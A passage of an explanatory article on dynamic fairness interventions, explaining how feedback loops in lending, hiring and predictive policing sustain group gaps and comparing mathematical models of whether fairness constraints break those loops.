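# Dynamic fairness interventions and whether they break feedback loops in automated decisions

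## Feedback loops, fairness criteria and interventions that look across time

A feedback loop in automated decision-making is a cycle in which a system's decisions change the people or data that its later decisions depend on. Banks, employers, police forces and advertisers use software that scores people or places, and acting on those scores can start this cycle. A small gap between two social groups may then grow, or persist for years, without anyone intending it. Dynamic fairness interventions change a decision rule, using past decisions, predicted future effects, or both, to steer group outcomes over time.

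Dynamic fairness interventions belong to algorithmic fairness, the part of computer science concerned with unequal treatment by automated systems. Most work in the field judges a system on a single round of decisions. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls this static fairness, because this approach treats the population as constant, and surveys newer work that drops the assumption.

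### One lender, two groups

The usual example is a lender. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) describes a bank that lends to every applicant whose credit score is above a cut-off. When a borrower repays, the bank makes a profit and the borrower's score rises, but a default loses the bank money and lowers the score.

Suppose this bank serves two groups, A and B, and B's scores start out lower. This year the bank refuses more of B's applicants. Next year many of A's borrowers return with a repaid loan on file, while the people the bank refused in B either return with much the same scores or do not return. The bank also retrains its scoring model on this year's repayment records, most of which come from A. All of this can happen without prejudice at the bank, and even if the bank does not know who belongs to which group.

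Three separate feedback loops are involved. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 papers and sorts the loops in them into five narrower types, which fit within these three.

Decisions change people's prospects. In what Pagan and colleagues call the "individual" loop, a loan can pay for training that makes the borrower better able to repay. In the "feature" loop, repayment can raise the borrower's measured score, whether or not their underlying ability to repay changes. In the "outcome" loop, a high interest rate charged because the model predicted a default can itself cause the default.

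**Decisions change which data the system collects.** Lenders observe repayment only among people who got a loan, employers observe skill only among people they hired, and predictive policing systems register crime only where officers patrol. This problem is called selective labels, and it hides mistaken rejections because outcomes are visible only for people who were approved. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls encountering it while consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare a machine-learning model with its human loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to predict default on loans that officers had made, but there were no such records for applicants whom the model would have approved and officers had refused. One remedy is exploration, which means making some decisions in order to learn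 about people the system has little data on. For instance, the lender might approve a few applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay.

**Decisions change who applies.** In the lending model in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a group that is repeatedly refused loans gradually stops applying. This also worsens the data loop, because a group that doesn't apply produces no records. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that works poorly for people with non-native accents. Those people stop using it, and its makers then collect speech mostly from native speakers.

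All of these loops can operate at once in lending, but not all of them are harmful. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommendation system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the loop supplied accurate new click data that eliminated the error. Whether a given loop widens a gap therefore has to be established case by case.

### What the static criteria compare

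A static fairness criterion is a condition on one round of decisions that ignores what those decisions cause later. Three such criteria recur in the literature. Demographic parity requires that every group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the other two. In lending, equal opportunity requires that, among applicants who would repay, the lender approve the same share in every group. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for applicants who would default.

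Let D = 1 stand for approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and G for the group. Demographic parity requires P(D = 1 | G) to be the same for A and B. Equal opportunity requires P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) to be the same for both groups, and equalised odds requires this of both P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G).

The table shows an invented round of lending with 100 applicants from each group. The lender sets its cut-offs so that 80% of the good borrowers in each group get a loan.

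| | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved / total | 48 / 60 (80%) | 32 / 40 (80%) | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| Would default: approved / total | 8 / 40 (20%) | 18 / 60 (30%) | Equalised odds |
| All applicants: approved / total | 56 / 100 (56%) | 50 / 100 (50%) | Demographic parity |

This lender satisfies equal opportunity and fails the other two criteria. The qualification rate, the share of a group that would succeed if given the favourable decision, is 60% in A and 40% in B, so even a lender with perfect foresight would violate demographic parity by approving 60 people in A and 40 in B. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. They also object that a lender could meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

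None of the three criteria measures what happens to the applicants afterwards. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. Suppose that a repaid loan adds 50 points to a credit score, a default subtracts 100, and a refusal changes nothing. Averaged over all 100 applicants, group A gains 16 points and group B loses 2. If a default subtracts only 50 points, A gains 20 and B gains 7. The table and the result on every criterion are the same in both cases, but B ends up worse off in the first and better off in the second. The delayed-impact result of Liu and colleagues is the general form of this point.

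A more practical difficulty is that no real lender could fill in the table. It would see the 48 repaid loans in A and the 32 in B, but not the 12 people in A and the 8 in B whom it refused and who would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. If the lender checks equal opportunity using only the people it accepted, the gap is always zero, because the acceptance rate among them is 100% in both groups. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on repayment outcomes.

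Filling in missing outcomes with predictions helps only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. For each group, the error in the estimated qualification rate equals the refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error among the people refused. A lender that assumed every refused applicant would have defaulted would estimate the qualification rates in the table at 48% and 32%, a gap of 16 points when the true gap is 20. The lender could also shrink the measured gap, without changing the true one, by changing whom it refuses.

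### Correcting the past and planning ahead

Dynamic interventions come in two kinds, and some systems combine them. A backward-looking intervention corrects for earlier decisions, for example by reweighting data, making up a shortfall or adjusting a bid. Suppose the lender in the table aims for equal approval rates. Halfway through the year, it finds that it has approved 56% of A's applicants and 50% of B's, so for the next few weeks it approves more of B's borderline cases until the two groups' overall approval rates match. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) automates this sort of correction with a method that nudges each new decision towards a fairness target, and nudges more strongly as the record of past decisions becomes more unfair.

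Such a correction needs little more than a good record, but that record contains nothing about how the extra loans will affect the people who get them. If B's borderline applicants mostly default, approving more of them to make up the shortfall will damage their credit.

A forward-looking intervention bases today's decisions on their predicted effects on later rounds. Suppose the lender offers one-year loans of $1,000 at 10% interest, so that it earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $1,000 when a borrower defaults. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying brings an expected loss of $10. A lender that considers only the coming year refuses, and it refuses again next year because the applicant's chance of repaying is still 90%. But suppose repaying one loan would raise the applicant's chance of repaying the next to 95%. The second loan would then bring an expected profit of $45. That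 loan is worth about $40 today, after allowing for the 10% risk that the first loan fails. This more than covers the $10 expected loss on the first loan, so a lender that counts both years approves it.

Here profit alone justified the loan. Forward-looking interventions usually also consider the group's own gains. Liu and colleagues sketch a version in which the bank accepts somewhat lower profits to lend more to the disadvantaged group, but does not lend to people whom a loan would probably harm. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to online platforms, where a group that gets less exposure becomes less active and then gets even less exposure.

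The two-year calculation also changes how one should compare lending rules. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, argue for testing each rule on the population it produces, not on the data the lender already had. A rule that looks too generous on the old data may turn out to cost the lender less once its borrowers have changed.

This approach depends on predicting how decisions will affect people. In the example, lending is justified only by the predicted rise from 90% to 95%, and a lender that had refused all such applicants would have no data on that rise. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that planners must either know these effects already or learn them through exploration, which can be hard to defend when it means, for example, that a judge decides some bail cases at random.

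### The Markov decision process

Researchers who plan ahead usually write the problem as a Markov decision process. The name sounds harder than the idea, which has four parts:

- The **state** is the situation at the start of a round. In lending this could be the applicants' incomes, scores and groups.
- The **action** is what the decision-maker does, here approve or refuse.
- The **transition** is the rule, often involving chance, that turns this round's state and action into the next round's state. A repaid loan moves a borrower to a higher score.
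- The **reward** is what the decision-maker gains in the round, such as interest earned minus money lost to defaults.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be part of the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The aim is to find the policy with the largest total reward over many rounds, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The common way to search for it is reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error.

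A lender's profit does not include a term for fairness, so fairness has to be added, either by penalising the gap between groups in the reward or by constraining the policy. In their paper on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues constrain the policy, maximising the lender's total reward while keeping the gap within a small tolerance in every round.

A model's states and transitions determine which feedback loops it can represent. Palit and colleagues criticise earlier lending models of this kind for holding application behaviour fixed, however often the lender rejected a group. In their model, the probability that someone applies depends on the approvals their group has seen. A model without that link may still describe credit scores well, but it cannot be used to test whether an intervention keeps people applying.

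### Where repeated decisions settle

An equilibrium is a state that repeated decisions leave unchanged. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It is unstable if a small disturbance sends the system away from it, like a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl.

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to a group's qualification rate. In their model, the people qualified in the next round are those who stay qualified plus those who become qualified. If 90% of the qualified stay qualified each round and 20% of the unqualified become qualified, a group that starts at 40% rises to 48%, then to about 54%, and settles at two-thirds, where losses and gains balance. It settles there from any starting rate.

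In reality those percentages depend on the decisions. Approval may give people resources and encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may leave them with less reason to make an effort. Since the decisions also depend on the qualification rate, there can be more than one equilibrium. In the classic example from labour economics, Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) considers employers who believe that workers from one group are less often qualified and therefore hold them to a higher standard for the better jobs. Those workers see a smaller return on training, so fewer of them train, which makes the employers' belief correct. This alone can lead two groups with identical abilities to different equilibria.

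Whether a temporary intervention can have a lasting effect depends largely on the number of equilibria. For example, group B's qualification rate might settle at 30% from any starting point below 45%, and at 60% from any starting point above it. If a programme raised the rate to 40% and then ended, the rate would fall back to 30%, but if it raised the rate to 50%, the rate would keep rising to 60% after the programme ended. If a single equilibrium attracts every starting point, no temporary intervention will have a lasting effect, whatever its size.

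*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) identifies conditions under which no choice of cut-offs leads to equality in the long run. The remaining option is to alter the transition itself, and the paper studies one way to do this, which is to change the financial penalties that follow a late payment. Such a change can work only while the new penalties stay in force, so it is closer to a permanent reform than to a temporary intervention.

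### Holding the gap or breaking the loop

Coate and Loury asked whether the gains that affirmative action brings to minority workers could continue without the policy becoming permanent. Supporters expected a temporary programme to be enough, because workers would get the chance to show their ability and employers would drop their stereotypes. Critics expected lower standards to confirm the stereotypes, so the policy would have to be permanent to protect the gains. The same question applies to any intervention in a feedback loop, because gains that depend on the intervention staying in place are easy to confuse with gains that would continue after it ended.

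An intervention holds the gap between groups if the gap shrinks or stops growing, but only while the intervention runs. It achieves a lasting break if the gap stays closed after the intervention is withdrawn. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, aim for a lasting break. Their model requires equal hiring rates only at the entry stage and leaves later hiring unrestricted. As the disadvantaged group's record improves, its younger members face better conditions for investing in education, until employers hire equally without being required to.

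Showing that an intervention holds the gap requires evidence that the gap is smaller than it would have been over the same period without the intervention. That evidence can come from a similar lender or region that did not intervene, or at least from a credible estimate. A before-and-after comparison is not enough because, as Liu and colleagues note, background economic conditions may outweigh the effect of lending decisions over longer periods.

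Testing whether an intervention has broken a feedback loop for good requires switching it off and continuing to measure. In the lender's example, the loop is broken if the gap closes under the programme and stays closed through several rounds of ordinary lending. If the gap instead falls from 20 points to 5 and drifts back towards 20 after the lender returns to its ordinary rule, the programme was only keeping the gap small while it ran. The follow-up has to be long enough for the results of one round of lending to affect later decisions. With five-year loans, a single year without the gap widening after withdrawal is very weak evidence that the loop is broken.

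While a quota is in force, equal approval rates show only that the lender is complying with it. Better evidence comes from quantities that the rule does not set directly, such as qualification rates, wealth or the number of people who apply. Evaluations should report these separately for each group, because a gap can close when the better-off group declines. The lender's accuracy is not a substitute for these measures. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, by Valdrighi and colleagues, shows that a lender's error costs can fall because applicants have become less qualified, which makes refusing them more often correct.

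A study that never switches the intervention off can therefore show, at most, that the gap did not reopen while the intervention was running. The loop may have been broken years earlier, making the intervention redundant, but the data would look the same if the gap were going to reopen the year after the intervention stopped.

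## Mathematical models of decisions that change people's prospects

Economists and computer scientists have built many models of the feedback loop in which a decision changes a person's chance of succeeding next time. Most assume the decision-maker has correct statistics about both groups, so any gap that persists between the groups comes from the decisions' effects on people, not from faulty data. Their results on demographic parity conflict: in one model it is the only common fairness criterion that stops a group from losing every place, while in another it lowers the disadvantaged group's credit scores.

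### Fifty places for 300 people

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, describe an institution that hands out a fixed number of places each round, which could be loans or jobs. In their main example there are 50 places for a disadvantaged group B of 100 people and a group A of 200. Everyone has a score drawn from an exponential distribution, in which most scores are low and a few are high. If a group's mean score is μ, the share of its members above a cut-off θ is exp(−θ/μ). The institution picks the 50 highest scores, so the cut-off solves

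100 × exp(−θ/μ_B) + 200 × exp(−θ/μ_A) = 50.

The people with the top 50 scores are, by definition, the ones who would succeed, so the institution makes no mistakes. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, applies the same cut-off to everyone, and doesn't need to know anyone's group. The only criterion it can fail is demographic parity.

After each round, a group's mean changes according to

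new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + β × share of the group approved.

The leak rate α is 0.5, so a group loses half its score each round, for instance because living costs use up savings. The gain β is 5 per approval. At an equilibrium the new mean equals the old one, so the mean is β/α = 10 times the share approved. If B gets no places, its mean is 0. Group A then gets 50 places for 200 people, so its share is 25% and its mean is 2.5.

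This state is stable because B's scores are so far below the cut-off that B would gain practically no places from a small improvement, and half of that improvement would be lost by the next round. The reverse state, in which A has nothing and B has a mean of 5, also exists. Under demographic parity, one-sixth of each group gets places regardless of its scores, so both means settle at 5/3.

Suppose B starts with a mean of 1.6 and A with 1.7. Without a constraint, the cut-off is about 2.99, and 15.5% of B and 17.3% of A exceed it. B's new mean is 0.5 × 1.6 + 5 × 0.155 = 1.57 and A's is 0.5 × 1.7 + 5 × 0.173 = 1.71, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.14. Under parity, the share is 16.7% in both groups, the new means are 1.63 and 1.68, and the gap falls to 0.05. The two rules differ by only about one place out of 50 in this round, but B's mean falls without the constraint and rises under parity,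 while A's does the reverse.

| Rounds completed | Mean of B, no constraint | Mean of A, no constraint | Gap, no constraint | Gap, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.0001 |

Paaßen and colleagues conclude that demographic parity breaks the vicious cycle, and it does while the rule is in force. The two groups' cut-offs also converge, so the institution eventually selects the 50 best people overall again, even under parity. This might suggest that the rule could then end.

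It cannot, because equality is unstable without it. Near equality, a small rise in a group's mean raises its approved share by (share × θ/μ²) times the rise. The share there is 1/6, the mean is 5/3 and the cut-off is 5/3 × ln 6. With a gain of 5 per approval, a group that is slightly ahead therefore wins back 0.5 × ln 6 of its lead through extra places, and it keeps another 0.5 from the previous round. Each round multiplies the gap by

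1 + 0.5 × (ln 6 − 1) ≈ 1.40.

In their appendix, Paaßen and colleagues give the general result that, for exponentially distributed scores, equality is unstable when there are places for fewer than 1/e (about 37%) of the people. They find similar instability for the Pareto distribution, which has more very high scores.

If the two groups' means were exactly equal, they would stay equal, but a chance difference between the groups' applicants in any one round would start the gap growing again, in favour of whichever group was ahead. In this model, demographic parity keeps the gap steady but does not permanently break the feedback loop.

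The gap could reopen so slowly that an evaluator who checked ten rounds after the rule ended might easily conclude that the programme had worked permanently. Ten rounds of parity shrink a gap of 0.10 to about 0.0001. Ten rounds after the rule ends, the gap is still only about 0.003, and it takes about 21 rounds to return to 0.10.

Parity also lowers group A's mean score, which would be 2.5 if the group got every approval and is 1.67 under the rule. The sum of everyone's scores settles at 500 in either case, because 50 approvals always add the same amount. An approval never hurts anyone in this model. Paaßen and colleagues say the model is not necessarily realistic, and that they built it to show that a perfectly accurate classifier can sustain inequality in some settings.

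### When a loan can hurt the borrower

In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, approval can do harm. They assume that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the average change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is zero at p = 2/3. Below a 67% chance of repayment, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average.

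The bank's own break-even point depends on how much it loses on a default. In one version of the example, it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If the profit on a repaid loan is 1 and the probability of repayment is p, the bank's average profit is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 80%. In the other version, it loses ten times as much, and the break-even point is 10/11, or about 91%.

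| Chance of repayment | Average change in score | Bank's average profit (default costs 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.50 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 60% | −15 | −1.00 |

A bank that only wants profit lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so it never reaches the harmful range. Liu and colleagues prove this for any bank that is more cautious than its borrowers need to be, which they consider the normal case because a bank risks the whole loan to earn the interest. Such a bank refuses people between 67% and 80%, whom a loan would help, so a constraint that made it lend a little more to group B would help B.

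Demographic parity can push it much further. The bank can equalise approval rates by refusing more of A, approving more of B, or both, and it chooses the mixture that costs it least. In that mixture, the loss on the last loan to B, weighted by B's share of the population, equals the profit on the last loan to A, weighted by A's share. Liu and colleagues use shares of 18% for B and 82% for A. A cut-off of 60% in B, where the bank loses 1 per loan, then balances a cut-off of about 84% in A, where it earns 0.22. The bank would accept these cut-offs, although its last loans to B lower the borrowers' scores by 15 points on average.

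Group size matters a lot here. If A and B were equally large, a 60% cut-off in B would be worth it to the bank only if the last borrower in A were certain to repay.

Harmful loans lower a group's average score only if they lose more points than the group's other loans gain. Suppose the bank lends to 20 people in a group of 100, each with a 90% chance of repaying. The group gains 1,050 points in total. If parity then requires 30 more loans to people who each have a 50% chance of repaying, the group loses 1,125 points on those loans, and its average falls by 0.75 points instead of rising by 10.5. Liu and colleagues call a fall in the group's average "active harm".

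"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested its theory on 301,536 credit scores of white and black borrowers from 2003. Demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score when a default lost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when it lost ten times that profit. At the higher loss, the bank lends less to everyone, so it can match its approval rate for white borrowers with fewer risky loans to black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not lower black borrowers' average score in either case.

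The scores and repayment rates in this test came from real records, but the 75 and 150 points were assumptions and no actual loans were made. The test also covers only one round of lending, so it cannot show the effects of repeated lending.

Liu and colleagues show that either demographic parity or equal opportunity can help where the other harms, so equal opportunity is not always safer. It can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, B, when that group is very unequal internally and its good borrowers are concentrated at the top of the score range. The bank may then already be approving a larger share of good borrowers in B than in A, and equalising the two shares means approving fewer people in B.

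Errors in the scores can make both criteria more attractive. If the bank systematically underestimates B's scores, it starts out lending too little to B, so a constraint can increase lending by more before it does harm.

### Quotas and the incentive to train

Coate and Loury built their model around people's decisions about how hard to try, which the two models above leave out. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, calls their paper an important precursor of the dynamic models in algorithmic fairness.

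Workers in the model choose whether to train, and employers see only an imperfect signal of whether they did. Training is worthwhile if it raises a worker's chance of the better job by enough, which depends on the employer's standard. The incentive to train is strongest at an intermediate standard, because training makes little difference when almost nobody or almost everybody passes.

The table gives an invented example. Training costs have the same distribution in both groups, so in each group 10% of workers will train if training raises their chance of getting the better job by 50 percentage points, 25% if the increase is 55 points, and 50% if it is 60 points.

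| | Trained workers who pass | Untrained workers who pass | Gain from training | Share who train | Share in better jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 50% | 50% |
| Group B before the quota | 65% | 10% | 55 points | 25% | 24% |
| Group B under the quota, bad outcome | 95% | 45% | 50 points | 10% | 50% |
| Group B under the quota, good outcome | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 50% | 50% |

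Group B starts out trapped by the self-fulfilling stereotype: employers hold its workers to a strict standard, and few of them train. A quota then requires employers to give the better job to half of each group. If B is a small minority, the cheapest way to comply is to lower B's standard and leave A's unchanged, for much the same reason that Liu's bank lends further down the scale in the smaller group. Under the lower standard, an untrained B worker has a 45% chance of getting the better job, and only 10% of the group trains.

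The quota has doubled B's share of better jobs but cut the share of B workers with the skills for those jobs by more than half. Employers still believe, correctly, that B workers are less productive. Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action can have this result even when the groups start with identical abilities. If the quota ended at that point, employers would have good reason to raise the standard for B workers sharply, so the quota could never be safely removed.

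The same quota can also work as its supporters hope. If employers come to expect B workers to train as often as A workers do, they hold B workers to the same standard, half of B trains, and the expectation is correct. The quota then no longer constrains anyone, and ending it changes nothing as long as those beliefs hold. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) call the two outcomes the "patronising" and the "benign" equilibrium, and say they are equally plausible in theory.

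### A rule for entry jobs only

Hu and Chen try to produce the benign result by design, applying their equal-hiring rule only to entry jobs. In the later, unrestricted market, employers look at each worker's record of good and bad results. Hu and Chen assume that ability has the same distribution in both groups, and that training is cheaper for members of a group with a better reputation, measured by the share of the group that has recently produced good results.

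Group B starts with the worse reputation, so its members pay more to train. To hire equal shares, employers have to require less training from B than from A. Since ability is equally distributed, this brings in equally able workers from both groups. As B's reputation improves and training gets cheaper, employers can require more training from B, and the gap between the two requirements shrinks each round. Hu and Chen prove that under the entry rule the market has a single stable equilibrium, in which the groups are equal.

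They also compare this equilibrium with what happens when employers ignore group membership or use it to predict skill. Both practices can preserve the gap indefinitely. Ignoring group membership holds B workers to a training level that is harder for them to reach than for A workers. When employers can take on additional skilled workers at the top wage, the equal outcome leaves B workers better off and no A worker worse off.

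Placing the rule at the entry stage also avoids much of the problem in Coate and Loury's model, where the quota applies to the better job itself and a worker can get that job without the skill. In Hu and Chen's model, a looser entry requirement gets a worker hired, but keeping a well-paid job afterwards depends on results, and effort on the job is easier for people who trained.

Whether the rule can be temporary is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The theorem about a stable equilibrium assumes the entry rule is still in force. Hu and Chen argue that the rule can end because employers would choose equal shares anyway once the groups are equal. The same was true in the model of Paaßen and colleagues, where parity required no sacrifice once the groups were equal, yet the gap reopened after the rule ended. For the feedback loop to stay broken, equality must survive small shocks without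 the rule, which the theorem as stated doesn't cover. A few bad years could in principle lower B's reputation and turn the feedback against it again.

### When acceptance helps and when it breeds complacency

In *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2019) study a more general version of the problem. In their model, an institution selects everyone above a cut-off. According to *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), the selection then changes how qualified each group is in the next round. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) summarise the result as conditions under which affirmative action improves long-run outcomes despite its short-term drawbacks.

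Zhang and colleagues point to two assumptions that make equality easier to reach in that model. The institution can observe who is qualified, and equally qualified people who get the same decision have the same prospects afterwards, regardless of group. In their own model, the institution must infer who is qualified from a score, and the probability of becoming or staying qualified after an acceptance or a refusal can differ between groups.

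The most important factor is whether the leg-up effect of acceptance is stronger or weaker than the opposite effect, "lack of motivation". An invented example shows how much the two cases can differ. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an institution accepts people regardless of their qualifications.

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified person becomes qualified, if accepted / refused | 30% / 10% | 10% / 30% |
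| Qualified person stays qualified, if accepted / refused | 90% / 80% | 80% / 90% |
| Long-run qualification rate when the institution accepts 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Long-run qualification rate when the institution accepts 70% | 65% | 48% |

The two groups look identical while the institution accepts half of them. When it starts accepting 70%, one group improves by 8 points and the other declines by 9.

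Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups whose scores are equally informative but whose responses to decisions differ. If the leg-up effect dominates, demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged. If lack of motivation dominates, neither criterion narrows the gap, and both can widen it. In both cases, the disadvantaged group never overtakes the other.

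The results change again if both groups respond to decisions in the same way but have different score distributions. Suppose unqualified people in B tend to get lower scores than unqualified people in A, and being accepted makes people more likely to be qualified later. If a successful applicant is valuable enough to the institution, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification rates. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may leave A with the lower rate. If the groups would have reached equal rates without intervention, but equally qualified members of each have different score distributions, either criterion makes the rates unequal.

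These theorems compare applying the criterion forever with never applying it. They also assume that each case has only one equilibrium, so a static criterion can at best keep the gap as it is.

Sometimes no pair of cut-offs can make the two groups' long-run qualification rates equal. In the leg-up example, the group's long-run rate is 33% if the institution accepts nobody and 75% if it accepts everybody. If the other group's rate could never fall below 80%, the two rates could not be equal. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the probabilities in such cases, for example by supporting people after a refusal as well as after an acceptance. Raising any of the four probabilities always raises the group's long-run qualification rate.

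To test the theory on realistic scores, the researchers combined real credit data with invented responses to decisions. When black and white borrowers responded in the same way, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. The gap in repayment rates was larger when black borrowers had lower chances of becoming or staying able to repay. In a similar exercise with criminal justice data, some combinations of probabilities made reoffending rates swing up and down from round to round without ever settling.

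### What fairness costs the lender

A lender might accept a constraint for a few years if it paid off later, so the cost over time affects whether a forward-looking intervention is practical. Jabbari and Wang study this cost in a model based on the one by Liu and colleagues. They consider a lender's decisions fair if the two groups' average scores afterwards differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The "price of fairness" is the largest share of its maximum profit that a lender can lose by meeting this requirement.

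As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the worst-case loss over a single round approaches 100% of profit, even when the two groups have nearly identical scores. Suppose, for example, that the groups have the same average score, but only a handful of people in A are good risks, and no loan would help anyone in B. Lending to the handful would raise A's average and open a gap. A lender who must keep the averages equal therefore can't lend to anyone, and loses all of its small profit.

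Results are much better over many rounds. Jabbari and Wang propose an "investment" policy that lends to everyone whose score would rise on average, including people on whom the lender expects to lose money at first. With Liu and colleagues' numbers, this would add borrowers whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%. Their scores drift upwards to the top of the scale. The advantaged group reaches the same maximum, which closes the gap among borrowers. The lender then earns the most it can from all of them, so its early losses become small in comparison.

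Jabbari and Wang prove two versions of this result, each holding with at least 99% probability. In the first, the lender updates a score after every loan and keeps lending to those who have always repaid. The gap shrinks by a guaranteed amount, and the price of fairness falls to roughly the borrowers' chance of default. In the second, the lender makes a series of loans to each person before updating the score, and the price of fairness falls to zero over a long enough period.

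If the lender went back to maximising short-term profit after everyone had reached the top score, it would still lend to the same people, since in the first version a borrower with that score always repays. The model is therefore one of the few here that imply a lasting break in the feedback loop. But the gap closes only for people who get loans. The policy never lends to anyone whom a loan would probably harm, and the tolerance has to be large enough to cover any gap that remains because of those people.

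The first version also requires every borrower to have a very small chance of default, which is hard to reconcile with investing in risky people. If "very small" means 1%, a loan loses money on average only when a default costs the lender more than 99 times its profit on a repaid loan. For a lender charging 10% interest, a default costs about ten times that profit. At ordinary interest rates, every loan would therefore be profitable on average, so the policy would amount to normal lending, with no risky borrowers to invest in.

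The second version avoids that assumption, but it requires every loan to raise the borrower's expected score by at least one point. In a simulation with a million borrowers and 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit. The simulated repayment rates violated one of the first theorem's assumptions, so the result may hold in some cases the proof doesn't cover.

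### Failure, effort and scarcity

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from different assumptions about how much failure harms the person who fails. If repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 75, a loan helps, on average, anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, so demographic parity can help many applicants whom a profit-maximizing bank would reject. If defaulting subtracts 300 points, the borrower's break-even chance of repaying rises to 80%. The bank's is also 80% when a default costs it four times its profit on a repaid loan, so every unprofitable loan then harms the borrower on average. In the model of Paaßen and colleagues, failure does no harm, so more places are always better for the group that gets them.

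The harm a refusal does to the applicant also matters. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, reasoning that a refused application lowers a credit score only slightly compared with a default. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a refused applicant applies to several other lenders, and each application can lower the score again. If a refusal lowered the score by 15 points in total, a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would be no worse off with the loan than without it. Some of the lending that counts as harmful in Liu's example would then be harmless. In the Eutopia simulator, refusals do further harm because people who see their group refused stop applying.

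Effort is harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that the probabilities in their model can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. In a laboratory test of Coate and Loury's version of the problem, Kidd and colleagues easily reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium, but participants' behaviour diverged from the predicted patronising equilibrium. This is mildly encouraging for quotas, although a laboratory game leaves out most of what makes training expensive. Quotas that governments later withdrew are a better test.

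One group's gain has to be another's loss only when resources are scarce. The bank in Liu's model and the lender in Jabbari and Wang's can approve any number of people, and Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their model leaves out limits on places, such as those in college admissions. *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (Simonetto and Notarnicola, 2022) models a government that divides a limited budget between communities every year. In simulations of health and education subsidies, the government could steer communities towards similar outcomes, but this similarity was easily lost when it also tried to give each community a similar amount. Welfare in the model decays without funding, so equal outcomes also depend on continued subsidies.

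Scarcity can also determine whether a temporary programme is enough. Paaßen and colleagues consider only cases where places are rare, but their equations can be run with 150 places for the same 300 people. Each round then shrinks a small gap to about 0.85 of its size, so equality is stable without any constraint. Total exclusion is also stable, with means of 0 for B and 7.5 for A, and the tipping point lies where B's mean is about 1.2. A single round of demographic parity would lift B's mean from 0 to 2.5, past the tipping point, so the gap would keep closing after the institution dropped the rule. With 50 places, equality is itself the tipping point, so no temporary programme is long enough.

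## Mathematical models of decisions that change the data

In most of the models above, the decision-maker has correct statistics about both groups. In practice, decisions often determine which data the decision-maker collects, so two identical groups can look different in the records. The difference can last for years because nobody collects the data that would correct it.

The standard example is predictive policing, which sends officers back to places where they have already recorded many crimes.

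### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) worked out where PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts crime by location, would have sent police to look for drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran the company's published algorithm on police records and compared the results with an independent estimate of drug use based on census data and a national health survey.

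By this estimate, rates of drug use were fairly even across the city. But police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

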